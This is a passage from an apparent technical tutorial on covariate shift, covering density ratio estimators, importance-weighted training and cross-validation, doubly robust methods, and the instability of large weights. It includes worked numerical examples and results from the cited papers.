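For KLIEP with kernels centred on the data, the 2008 paper bounds the Hellinger distance between the estimated and true ratios. If both samples have size n and the model can represent the true ratio, the distance shrinks at the rate

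n^(−1/(2+γ)),

where γ lies between 0 and 2 and measures the complexity of the set of possible ratios. Halving the error takes about four times as much data when γ is near 0 and 16 times as much when it is near 2. For a one-dimensional ratio made up of Gaussian kernels, γ can be as close to 0 as desired. If the model cannot represent the ratio, an additional term reflects how closely it can approximate it. With a fixed set of functions, KLIEP converges to the best ratio the model can represent at the rate n^(−1/2).

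These results assume that the true ratio lies between two positive constants wherever inputs occur. This assumption is stronger than the bounded version of overlap because it also rules out ratios arbitrarily close to zero. The ratio of two normal densities with different means violates both bounds.

For uLSIF with a fixed set of functions, Kanamori and colleagues show that

E[J(θ̂)] = J(θ*) + C/n + smaller terms,

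where θ̂ is the solution from n training inputs, θ* is the solution with unlimited data and the same λ, and C depends on the functions, the distributions and λ. Apart from a constant, J is half the mean squared error, so the error approaches its limiting value at a rate of 1/n. The theorem requires the number of target inputs to grow faster than n², which makes the sampling error in h negligible. It therefore says little about an analyst with many training inputs and few target inputs.

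The theorem also assumes a fixed number of kernels, although more data would normally justify a more flexible model. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of Kernel-Based Least-Squares Density-Ratio Estimation*, remove this limit with KuLSIF, a version that searches the whole space of functions a kernel generates, and derive its convergence rate. KuLSIF still has the closed-form solution and the leave-one-out score.

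Numerical stability is a separate issue from sampling error. The condition number of a matrix, which for H + λI is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, limits how much solving the system can magnify relative errors. With k Gaussian kernels, the eigenvalues of H lie between 0 and k, so

condition number of (H + λI) ≤ (k + λ)/λ.

With 100 kernels and λ = 0.1, the bound on the condition number is 1,001, which corresponds to losing about three of the 16 digits in double-precision arithmetic. With λ = 0 there is no bound, and wide kernels can make the system almost impossible to solve accurately. The 2010 review cites a proof that ratio fitting has better condition numbers than KMM.

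### The authors' comparisons

Both teams tested their methods on the normal distributions from the previous section's dimension experiment, where the target mean of the first feature is 1 instead of 0. Before measuring error, they divided each method's weights by their total, so mistakes of scale, such as uLSIF's shrinkage, did not count. In the 2008 paper, KLIEP was significantly more accurate than kernel density estimation and unregularised logistic regression. Logistic regression improved when Kanamori and colleagues added regularisation a year later. They described uLSIF as comparable to this version in accuracy and about five times faster, including cross-validation.

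This benchmark may still understate how well logistic regression can perform. The true ratio is exp(x₁ − 1/2), where x₁ is the first feature, so logistic regression on the raw features could represent it exactly. The researchers used Gaussian kernels instead, which put the methods on an equal footing but removed that advantage.

Kanamori and colleagues also compared the methods on the nine regression and classification datasets described earlier, and on outlier detection in 12 datasets with three proportions of outliers. They scored outlier detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method ranks a random outlier as more suspicious than a random normal example, and is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows prediction error relative to unweighted training and run times relative to uLSIF.

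| Method | Prediction error | Run time, prediction | Outlier AUC | Run time, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMM with median width | 1.17 | 3.50 | 0.608 | 751 |
| Logistic regression | 1.07 | 3.27 | 0.530 | 5.35 |
| KLIEP | 0.94 | 2.23 | 0.685 | 11.7 |
| uLSIF | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.661 | 1.00 |

KLIEP was slightly more accurate than uLSIF on both tasks, but uLSIF was faster. Sugiyama and colleagues recommended uLSIF for practical use in their 2009 overview, mainly because of its speed. Speed matters less now for problems with a few hundred examples. Run times also depend on the software, and the researchers used a commercial solver for KMM in the prediction experiments and a different one, in R, for outlier detection. This may explain part of the jump in KMM's run time from 3.5 to 751.

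The gains in prediction were small. KLIEP reduced the average error on all nine datasets, by between 1% and 14%. uLSIF reduced it on six, but increased it by 2% to 4% on three of the four kin datasets. Results on a single dataset varied between trials, with a typical standard deviation of 0.35. Over 100 trials, this gives each average a standard error of about 0.035, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

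The experiment's design also limited the possible gain. To create a shift, the researchers scaled a randomly chosen feature to lie between 0 and 1 and accepted each candidate for the target sample with probability min(1, 4c²), where c is the feature's value. They drew training examples from the rest of the data without this filter. If the feature is uniformly distributed, two thirds of candidates are accepted, so the largest true weight is only 1/(2/3) = 1.5. The results therefore show that direct fitting can help slightly under a mild shift, but they provide little evidence about shifts with weights of 10 or 100, where the correction matters most and estimation is hardest.

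In the 2008 comparison, KMM's accuracy also depended strongly on its kernel width. On the same nine datasets, KMM's average relative error was 0.98 with a width of 0.3 and 1.20 with a width of 1, compared with 0.95 for KLIEP. A well-chosen width brought KMM close to KLIEP, so much of KLIEP's practical advantage comes from its ability to choose the width from the data.

### What has replaced kernel models

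Gaussian kernels depend on distances between inputs, which become less informative as the number of features grows. With 1,000 independent standard normal features, the distance between two random inputs is about 45, with a standard deviation of only about 1. Almost all pairs are about equally similar, so a kernel hardly distinguishes an input's neighbours from other inputs. For images or text, raw distances also tend to reflect differences in pixels or word counts more than differences in meaning.

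Neural networks avoid fixed distances by learning which features distinguish the two samples. A network can use the same Bregman losses, with r(x) as its output instead of a sum of kernels. However, the analyst can no longer fit the model by solving a linear system, and loses the guarantee of a global optimum and a leave-one-out score that is quick to compute. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* is a recent example of work on such models.

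With a flexible network, the least-squares loss also has no lower limit on finite samples. If a network outputs 1,000 at every target input and 0 at every training input, the estimated loss is −1,000, yet all the training weights are zero. The uLSIF penalty prevents this by limiting the coefficients of a small set of kernels. A network needs some other constraint, such as a cap on its output or early stopping based on held-out loss.

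Kernel models remain important in theory. *Learning under Target Shift* cites a series of papers from 2022 to 2025 that give sharp guarantees for kernel methods under covariate shift. Its own results are for label shift with numerical outputs. The error of its kernel estimator, measured in the norm of the function space, shrinks at the rate n^(−s/(2s+2)), where s measures the smoothness of the true ratio. The rate is n^(−1/4) when s is 1 and approaches n^(−1/2) for very smooth ratios. No estimator can achieve a faster rate without further assumptions.

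The paper also analyses how errors in the estimated ratio affect the final prediction. With enough data to estimate the ratio, weighted regression converges as fast as ordinary kernel regression does without a shift. Otherwise, errors in the weights dominate, and adding labelled examples only to the regression does not restore the faster rate.

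## Training and selecting a model with the weights

After estimating a weight for each training example, an analyst can use the weights to fit a model and to choose between models or settings.

### The weighted loss

Weighted training chooses the parameters θ of a model f that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖θ‖²,

where w(xᵢ) is the estimated weight of training example i. The last term is an optional penalty on large parameters, and λ sets its strength. Any learning method that minimises a sum of losses can use weights in this way.

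For a linear model with squared loss, the solution has a closed form. Let X be a matrix with one row of features for each training example, y the vector of outputs and D a diagonal matrix of the weights. Without a penalty,

θ̂ = (XᵀDX)⁻¹XᵀDy.

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary least squares. A penalty adds nλI inside the inverse.

The simplest linear model predicts the same constant for every input, and the formula then gives the weighted average of the outputs. Suppose outputs in the two-type example average 1 for type A and 2 for type B. With 80 A and 20 B examples, the unweighted average is 1.2. With weights of 0.25 for A and 4 for B, the weighted average is (20 × 1 + 80 × 2)/100 = 1.8, which is the target average.

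Logistic regression predicts the probability π(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀx)) that y is 1 rather than 0. The weighted version minimises

−Σᵢ w(xᵢ) [yᵢ log π(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − π(xᵢ))].

This minimization problem has no closed-form solution, but it is convex, and at the minimum Σᵢ w(xᵢ)(yᵢ − π(xᵢ))xᵢ = 0. Newton's method finds the minimum by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems. An example with a weight of 4 affects the fit exactly as four copies of it would. It does not contain as much information as four separate examples, so software that treats the weights as counts will report standard errors that are too small.

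### Flattening the weights

In a small sample, a few heavily weighted examples can determine the result. Shimodaira compromised by raising each weight to a power τ between 0 (equal weights, so no correction) and 1 (full correction). At τ = 0.5, the weights of 0.25 and 4 become 0.5 and 2.

The table shows the effect on the constant model, assuming that the outputs of each type have a variance of 1 and that exactly a fifth of the training examples are type B. Bias is the gap between the expected prediction and the target average of 1.8. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

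| Exponent τ | Expected prediction | Squared bias | Variance, n = 10 | Expected squared error, n = 10 | Expected squared error, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

With 10 examples, partial correction is better than full correction or none, and the best exponent is about 0.6. With 100 examples, the best exponent is about 0.93. More data reduces the variance but not the bias, so the best exponent approaches 1 as the sample grows.

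Flattening also lowers the average weight, from 1 to 0.8 in this example at τ = 0.5. If the loss includes a penalty, this makes the penalty relatively stronger, so the analyst should rescale the weights to average 1. Two other ways to stabilise the fit are to strengthen the penalty and to replace the density ratio with a relative density ratio, which has an upper limit.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

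The best exponent depends on the data, so the analyst has to choose it, along with settings such as the penalty and the number of features. Analysts usually choose these by cross-validation, but the held-out examples come from the training distribution, so ordinary cross-validation estimates the training risk. With enough data, it would select the worse of the two models compared earlier, which has the lower training risk but the higher target risk (0.42 instead of 0.28). It would also tend to select an exponent of 0 however large the shift, because unweighted fitting minimises the training risk.

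Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed multiplying each held-out loss by its weight. If the analyst holds out one example at a time, the IWCV score is

(1/n) Σⱼ w(xⱼ) L(f₋ⱼ(xⱼ), yⱼ),

where f₋ⱼ is the model fitted without example j.

The expected value of the score is R(n − 1), the expected target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. Example j is not used to fit f₋ⱼ, so f₋ⱼ is a fixed function given the other n − 1 examples. By the reweighting identity, the expected value of w(xⱼ)L(f₋ⱼ(xⱼ), yⱼ) given those examples is the target risk of f₋ⱼ. Averaging over all possible sets of n − 1 examples gives R(n − 1). Every term in the sum has this expected value, so the score does too.

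The analyst wants R(n), the risk after training on all n examples. The difference between R(n − 1) and R(n) is usually small, so Sugiyama and colleagues call the score "almost unbiased". If the data are split into ten parts instead of n, each model trains on 90% of the data, and the bias may be larger.

The proof requires no assumptions about the model, the loss or the fitting method, so it covers error rates, neural networks and models fitted with flattened weights. The held-out losses must still be multiplied by the full weights, because the identity does not hold for flattened ones. Sugiyama and colleagues note that the same argument works for label shift if q(y)/p(y) replaces the density ratio.

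An unbiased score can still lead to the wrong choice if it varies a lot between samples. Suppose the two earlier models' losses are error rates, their errors are independent within each type, and the analyst compares the models on 100 held-out examples. The expected difference between their IWCV scores is 0.14 with a standard error of about 0.13, so IWCV would choose the wrong model about 13% of the time. Ordinary cross-validation would choose the wrong one about 76% of the time, but its standard error is less than half as large, so it could do better than IWCV under a mild shift. In their 2008 paper on KLIEP, Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that IWCV can be unstable and suggest slightly regularising its weights, which adds another setting to choose.

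The analyst also cannot use IWCV to choose between sets of weights, because smaller weights give a lower score and weights of zero would give the lowest. The analyst must therefore choose the weights first, using the ratio estimator's own held-out score, such as log loss for a classifier or J for uLSIF.

### The weighted Akaike criterion

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) estimates risk without holding out any data. A model fits its own training examples better than new ones, so the criterion adds a correction to the training loss. In the ordinary AIC, the correction is twice the number of parameters. Shimodaira derived a version for covariate shift:

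−2 Σᵢ w(xᵢ) log f(yᵢ|xᵢ) + 2 tr(GH⁻¹).

Here f(yᵢ|xᵢ) is the fitted model's probability or density for the observed output, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a model fitted with exponent τ, H is the average over the training data of w(x)^τ times the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. G is the average over the training data of w(x)^(1+τ) times ggᵀ, where g is the vector of first derivatives of the loss.

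If there is no shift and the model is correctly specified, G equals H and the trace is the number of parameters. Large weights increase the correction. In the two-type example, if a constant model is correct and the noise variance is 1, full weighting gives a trace of 3.25, which is the average squared weight. The penalty for the model's one parameter is then 3.25 times the ordinary AIC penalty.

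The weighted criterion suits models that have a likelihood, a fixed number of parameters and a single best setting of those parameters, provided the sample is large. It needs one fit per candidate, whereas ten-fold cross-validation needs ten. *Semi-supervised logistic discrimination via labeled data and unlabeled data* (2011) lists computing time, high variability and a tendency to undersmooth as drawbacks of cross-validation.

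Shimodaira's weighted AIC can compare logistic regression models by log loss, because logistic regression has a likelihood. Sugiyama and colleagues say that earlier criteria, including Shimodaira's, cannot handle classification, which is true if the analyst wants to compare error rates.

### Toy problems and brain–computer interfaces

In their 2007 paper, Sugiyama and colleagues tested IWCV on a regression problem with the same input distributions as the earlier kernel-width example, where most target inputs lie to the right of most training inputs. The largest true weight is about 29. They fitted straight lines to 150 points from a curve with added noise, and used ten-fold cross-validation to choose the exponent from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They also tested a two-class problem with 500 training examples. The table shows average target errors over 1,000 repetitions.

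| Problem | Exponent chosen by ordinary cross-validation | Exponent chosen by IWCV | Best exponent in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (mean squared error) | 0.356 | 0.077 | 0.069 |
| Classification (error rate) | 13.2% | 10.8% | 9.0% |

Noise accounts for 0.0625 of the regression error, so IWCV came close to the best possible result. These figures use the true density ratio. Errors were only slightly higher with a ratio of two estimated densities, but the inputs had just one or two features.

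The same paper's main application is brain–computer interfaces, which let a person operate a device through electrical signals recorded from the scalp. For example, a person can select one of two commands by preparing to move the left or right hand. The signals change between recording sessions, so a classifier trained in one session may do worse in the next.

The researchers used 14 datasets from five people, each dataset with 280 labelled training examples and between two and six features. The target inputs came from the first half of a later session, and the test examples from its second half. The researchers estimated the weights by fitting one normal distribution to the training inputs and another to the target inputs, then dividing the densities. Their baseline was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard classifier in this field that separates two classes with a straight boundary.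 LDA is equivalent to least squares with suitably scaled labels, so the weighted least-squares formula applies. The table shows error rates averaged over each person's datasets.

| Person | Datasets | LDA without weights | Weighted, ordinary cross-validation | Weighted, IWCV | Weighted, best exponent in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 34.9% | 35.4% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
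| 3 | 3 | 26.9% | 23.7% | 23.7% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| All | 14 | 19.6% | 19.1% | 18.9% | 18.2% |

Weighting with IWCV reduced the error on five datasets, increased it on one and made no difference on eight. Almost 90% of the total improvement came from person 3, for whom ordinary cross-validation did as well as IWCV. With that person excluded, the average error fell only from 17.6% to 17.5%.

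Sugiyama and colleagues point out that, for each person, weighting tended to help more when the two input distributions were further apart. But IWCV brought no improvement on the dataset with the largest measured shift, from person 4, and even the best exponent reduced the error there only from 21.3% to 20.0%. A change between sessions may also alter which command a given signal represents, which weighting cannot correct.

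In speaker identification, another application in Sugiyama and Kawanabe's book, a person's recorded voice changes with their health, their mood and the equipment, and collecting new labelled speech is expensive. The method estimates weights from old recordings and unlabelled new ones, fits a weighted kernel logistic regression and selects its settings by weighted cross-validation. Under the covariate shift assumption, the probability that a given sound comes from a particular speaker must be the same in both sets of recordings. A cold could break this assumption by making one speaker sound like another.

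### Natural shifts with little benefit

In *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Zhang, Yamane and colleagues (2020) included four regression datasets that they split along natural lines instead of creating a shift artificially. They compared unweighted training, training with flattened uLSIF weights, and a new method that learns the weights and the model together. The table shows target errors relative to an unweighted model with a cross-validated kernel width. The last three columns use the median distance as the kernel width.

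| Dataset (split by) | Weighted, cross-validated width | Unweighted, median width | Weighted, median width | One-step, median width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel use (origin) | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Bike sharing (semester) | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Parkinson's disease (age) | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Wine quality (type of wine) | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With cross-validated widths, weighting increased the error on all four datasets. With median widths, it made almost no difference on three and reduced the error on the car data. Even then, the error on the car data was higher than that of the unweighted model with a cross-validated width.

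Weighting did better on five classification datasets with artificial shifts. With cross-validated widths, it reduced the average error rate from 35.3% to 33.2%. Zhang and colleagues had chosen those splits to be especially hard for an unweighted classifier. The natural splits may also have changed p(y|x), for example if red and white wines with the same chemical measurements receive different quality scores.

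### Learning the weights and the model together

The usual two-step procedure treats the estimated weights as if they were correct, which is the objection Sugiyama raised in his 2023 slides. The one-step method starts from a bound on the target risk R(f) that holds for any weight function g, provided the loss never exceeds a constant C:

½R(f)² ≤ (E_p[g(x)L])² + C²E_p[(g(x) − w(x))²].

The bound follows from writing R(f) = E_p[wL] as E_p[gL] + E_p[(w − g)L]. The square of this sum is at most twice the sum of the squares of its two terms, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of E_p[(w − g)L] is at most C² times the mean squared error of the weights.

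Apart from a constant, that mean squared error is the uLSIF objective, so it can be estimated from the samples without knowing the true ratio. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) explains that the two-step procedure minimises the weight error first and the weighted loss afterwards, which generally does not minimise their combination. Zhang and colleagues instead alternate between updating the weights and training the model. They update the weights with the model fixed, by solving a linear system and replacing negative values with zero. They then retrain the model using those weights, and repeat both steps.

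For a fixed model and unlimited data, the best g is slightly below the true ratio, by an amount proportional to the model's average loss at each input. In the two-type example, with losses of 0.1 and 0.5 and C = 1, the weights become 0.21 and 3.80 instead of 0.25 and 4. The upper bound on the target risk is then 0.58, while the actual risk is 0.42.

The theoretical guarantee is loose in the same way. If the weight model can represent the true ratio, the learned model's risk is at most √2 times the lowest achievable risk, plus terms that shrink with the fourth root of the sample sizes. This risk is measured with a surrogate loss, such as squared loss, that is never below the original loss. Even with unlimited data, the guarantee allows a risk 41% above the lowest achievable. Weighted training with the true ratio has no such gap, so the main reason to use the one-step method is its performance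 in finite samples.

On a toy problem like the earlier one but with less noise, the one-step method had a mean squared error of 0.017, compared with 0.027 for flattened weighting and 0.052 for unweighted training. Noise accounts for 0.01 of each error. Tuning every setting jointly took 65 seconds instead of 2.7, but reusing uLSIF's settings for the weights cut the time to under a second without increasing the error.

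The researchers also trained small convolutional networks on images of clothing, rotated by about 45 degrees on average in the training data and 135 degrees in the target data. Accuracy was 60.1% without weights, 65.7% with flattened weights and 69.2% with the one-step method. The rotation leaves the correct label unchanged, so this experiment satisfies the covariate shift assumption by design.

### Doubly robust estimators

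Another way to reduce the effect of errors in the weights is to predict the missing target outputs as well. Kato and colleagues fit a flexible regression h(x) to the average output at each input, then use it to help train a simpler model f. They choose f to minimise

average over training of w(x)[(y − f(x))² − (h(x) − f(x))²] + average over target of (h(z) − f(z))².

The target average compares f with the predicted outputs. The training average uses real outputs to correct for errors in h.

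The estimator is doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the right model if either the weights or the regression h is correct. If the weights are correct, the reweighting identity makes the two terms containing h cancel on average, leaving the ordinary weighted loss. If h is correct, the expected value of the training average does not depend on f, so minimising the expression fits f to the correct target averages even if the weights are wrong.

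If the weights and h are both slightly wrong, the bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of their errors. In the earlier example of the constant model, the target average is 1.8. Suppose the estimated weight for type B is 2 instead of 4 and h predicts 1.9 for type B instead of 2, while both are correct for type A. Ordinary weighted least squares then gives 1.67, and averaging h over the target gives 1.72. The doubly robust estimate adds the weighted average training residual, 0.2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.04, to 1.72 and gives 1.76.

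Kato and colleagues use cross-fitting to keep overfitting in h or the weights from distorting the loss. Density ratio estimates usually converge more slowly than 1/√n, and the resulting bias can carry over to an ordinary weighted model. The product of two slowly shrinking errors can shrink faster than 1/√n, which lets the parameters of f converge at the usual rate.

An analyst who only wants accurate predictions might use h directly. The method is more useful to someone who needs a simple model with interpretable parameters, or confidence intervals for them. It also learns h from training labels, so it does not correct for changes in p(y|x).

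*Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) addresses large weights by weighting target inputs too. A training input gets the weight min(w, C) and a target input gets min(C/w, 1). With C = 2, type B has a training weight of 2 and a target weight of 0.5. Its weighted shares of the training and target inputs still match, since 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 × 0.5. A low target weight makes the classifier less confident, and an input type absent from training would get equal probabilities for every class. Equal probabilities reflect the lack of training data better than a confident guess, but the classifier still cannot learn the correct label.

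### When unweighted maximum likelihood is best

A more basic criticism, based on the theorem that Tian cites, is that a correctly specified model needs no weights. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study such models with d parameters. They measure excess risk, the target log loss above that of the true model. For unweighted maximum likelihood, with high probability and enough data, it is at most a constant times

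tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) log(d/δ) / n,

where δ sets the probability that the bound fails. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and target distributions, which measure how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values.

They also prove that any method has an expected excess risk of at least tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n) for some true parameters in any small region. In the worst case, therefore, no method can improve on unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

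For linear regression with independent standard normal training inputs, the trace is ‖α‖² + σ²d, where α is the target mean and σ is the target standard deviation in each direction. With ten features, shifting the mean of each by one standard deviation doubles the trace from 10 to 20, so the analyst needs about twice as much data. Weighting would increase the amount needed further. One example is the model y = θx plus noise, with training inputs of mean 0, target inputs of mean 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for both. In large samples, full weighting needs about 3.4 times as many examples as unweighted fitting for the same accuracy.

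The theorem holds without a bounded density ratio, but it requires a smooth loss with a single minimum on the training sample, training inputs that contain information about every parameter, and a large sample. For the paper's logistic regression example, the required sample size grows at least as fast as d⁴, though Ge and colleagues say this may be stricter than necessary.

If the model is misspecified, weighting can work better than not weighting, as in the earlier straight-line example. If the density ratio is bounded, the excess risk of weighted maximum likelihood over the best model in the family is at most a constant times tr(GH⁻¹) log(d/δ)/n, where G and H are the matrices from the weighted Akaike criterion at full weighting. Ge and colleagues show that no method can do much better in certain specially constructed cases, a weaker result than the one for well-specified models.

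Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that they are approximately well specified, but this does not mean the theorem covers them. A large neural network usually has many equally good parameter settings, which violates the single-minimum condition, and it may have more parameters than training examples. Ge and colleagues also cite work by Cong Ma, Reese Pathak and Martin Wainwright showing that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal for kernel regression, where the number of parameters is not fixed.

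In their 2008 paper, Sugiyama and colleagues argued that using a more complex model does not remove the need for weights. A model that is too complex has high variance, so the analyst must choose the right level of complexity, and this requires the weights because ordinary cross-validation is biased under shift. Weighting has no advantage in training an over-specified model, so the researchers limited the prediction models in their nine-dataset comparison to 50 kernels, a limit that favoured weighting.

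An analyst rarely knows whether a model is close enough to the truth to make weighting unnecessary. If the candidate exponents include 0, IWCV can select unweighted training, but highly variable weights may make the comparison too noisy to show whether weighting is needed.

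## When the weights become unstable

Large weights can make any weighted average unreliable, even when overlap holds and the analyst knows the density ratio exactly. Suppose inputs are of two types, A and B, and type B makes up 0.1% of the training distribution and half of the target. Each B input then has a weight of 500, and each A input has a weight of about 0.5. A training set of 1,000 examples contains one B input on average, but 37% of such sets contain none and 26% contain two or more. If the model's loss is 0.1 on A and 0.5 on B, the target risk is 0.30. The weighted training risk is 0.05 in a set with no B inputs, 0.30 in a set with one and 0.55 in a set with two. The estimate is unbiased because these errors average out over many training sets, but an analyst usually has only one.

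### Effective sample size

Suppose the loss has the same mean and the same variance σ² at every input. Given the weights, the weighted average Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ then has variance

σ² Σᵢ wᵢ² / (Σᵢ wᵢ)².

An unweighted average of m examples has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

m = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²,

which is the effective sample size. Since the true weights average 1, it is close to n/E_p[w²] in a large sample. The average squared weight in the original two-type example is 3.25, so 100 training examples are worth about 31. In the example with rare B inputs it is about 250, so 1,000 examples are worth about 4.

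The formula is only approximate because real losses vary with the input. If the heavily weighted inputs also have the most variable losses, the weighted average is less precise than the effective sample size suggests.

### A small shift in many features

Suppose the training inputs have d independent features, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target differs only in that each mean is 0.5. The density ratio is

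w(x) = exp(0.5 Σⱼ xⱼ − d/8).

Over the training distribution, log w is normal with mean −d/8 and variance d/4, so the average squared weight is exp(d/4).

| Features | Average squared weight | Effective examples out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 820 |
| 20 | 148 | 67 |
| 50 | 270,000 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0000001 |

The last two rows give effective sample sizes below 1, which no actual sample can have, so they mean only that the weights carry almost no usable information. With 100 features, the median weight is about 0.000004 for training inputs and 270,000 for target inputs. Only about one training input in 3.5 million has a weight above 270,000. So although the training density is above zero everywhere, a sample of 10,000 almost never includes an input like a typical target input.

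An unbounded density ratio does not always make the weights unstable. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives an example in which the mean of a single feature moves from 0 to 0.05. The ratio is unbounded, but the largest weights occur where both distributions have almost no probability. The average squared weight is 1.0025, so 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 9,975.

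### How many examples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, give a less demanding answer than the second moment. Let L be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the training distribution, which is the average of log w over target inputs. Let s be the typical distance of log w from that average. A sample of about exp(L) is then necessary and sufficient, give or take a few multiples of s in the exponent. More precisely, if n = exp(L + t), the average absolute error in estimating the target mean of a function f is at most

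‖f‖ (e^(−t/4) + 2√P_q(log w > L + t/2)),

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f over the target.

In the Gaussian example, L = d/8 and s = √d/2. With 100 features, exp(L) is about 270,000, far below the estimate of 7 × 10¹⁰ based on the second moment.

The two figures differ because extreme weights affect them differently. The average squared weight over training inputs equals the average weight over target inputs. With 100 features, that average comes mostly from target inputs whose log weight is near 37.5 or higher, and fewer than one target input in a million has a log weight above 37.5. If losses lie between 0 and 1, leaving these inputs out hardly changes the target risk. A training sample rarely contains one, but when it does, the estimate is enormous, which inflates the expected squared error. In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, Sanz-Alonso (2016) makes a related point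 about the choice of function to average. His proof that the larger sample is necessary uses the weight itself, which has no upper limit.

However, 270,000 examples would not give an accurate estimate here. Since s is 5, raising or lowering the exponent by s changes the sample size by a factor of about 150. The next table shows the largest weight to expect in a sample of n training inputs, defined as the weight that one training input in n exceeds. It also shows the share of target inputs whose weights are no larger than that.

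| Training examples | Largest weight to expect | Share of target with weights up to that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 440 | 10% |
| 270,000 | 20,000 | 30% |
| 40 million | 2.5 million | 67% |
| 7 × 10¹⁰ | 1 billion | 95% |

A sample of exp(L) examples begins to include inputs like those in the target, but covering 95% of the target takes about as many examples as the average squared weight implies. The average squared weight overestimates the number needed only when there are more features. With 400 features, exp(L) is e⁵⁰ and the average squared weight is e¹⁰⁰, while covering 95% of the target takes about e⁷¹ examples. No analyst could collect even e⁵⁰. The same exponential growth occurs when the ratio for a text is a product of one ratio per token, the word or word fragment that a language model processes at each step.

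### A bound for learning with known weights

An analyst who trains a model needs the weighted loss to be accurate for every candidate, not just one. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove a bound of this kind for losses between 0 and 1 and a known ratio. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in the family satisfies

target risk ≤ weighted training risk + 2^(5/4) √E_p[w²] × [(k log(2en/k) + log(4/δ))/n]^(3/8).

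Here k is the pseudo-dimension of the family of losses, which measures how many different patterns of high and low loss the family can produce. The ratio may be unbounded, but its second moment must be finite.

With k = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.41 without a shift. In the Gaussian example with ten features it is 1.42, which makes the bound uninformative because the risk cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.41 would take at least 28 times as much data, compared with about 12 times based on the effective sample size. The bound is pessimistic partly because its error shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). Cortes and colleagues recover the n^(−1/2) rate when the weights are bounded.

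The second moment also appears in their lower bound for bounded weights. If the family includes a model that is wrong everywhere, then with some fixed probability, the weighted risk of at least one model is off by at least √((E_p[w²] − 1)/(4n)).

Cortes and colleagues also show that weighting can fail with only two features. Training and target inputs each came from a mixture of two normal distributions, and the analyst knew the exact weights. Weighted training succeeded when the training standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, but at 0.3 times, the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 examples. For normal distributions, the weights have a finite second moment only if the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's.

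### The density chasm

All these results assume that the analyst knows the ratio. In practice, estimating it adds error, and Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, show that this error can be severe when the two samples are far apart. A classifier can then separate the samples almost perfectly without estimating the ratio well, which Rhodes and colleagues call the density-chasm problem. For example, suppose a target input has a true weight of 100,000 and the classifier gives it a weight of 1,000. With samples of equal size, the correct probability is 0.99999 and the estimated one is 0.999. The weight is wrong by a factor of 100, but the log loss on that input rises by only 0.001.

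One experiment used a classifier to estimate the ratio of two normal densities, both with mean 0. The numerator had a standard deviation of one millionth and the denominator had a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the true ratio, and exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly. The classifier could represent the true ratio exactly, and a grid search found the best value of its single parameter, so the error could not come from a poor model or a failed optimisation.

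In their experiments, classifiers usually worked well when the Kullback–Leibler divergence was below about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The Gaussian example reaches 20 nats at 160 features, where exp(L) is about 490 million, so even perfect weights would be useless with an ordinary training set. In that example, the variance of the true weights becomes a problem well before the chasm does.

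### Truncation

The simplest remedy is to replace every weight above a cap C with C. In the Gaussian example with ten features, a cap of 10 changes the weights of 1.2% of training examples and raises the effective sample size from 820 to about 2,200 out of 10,000. It also removes 13% of the total weight, so if losses lie between 0 and 1, the estimated risk can be too low by up to 0.13. More data will not reduce this bias unless the analyst also raises the cap.

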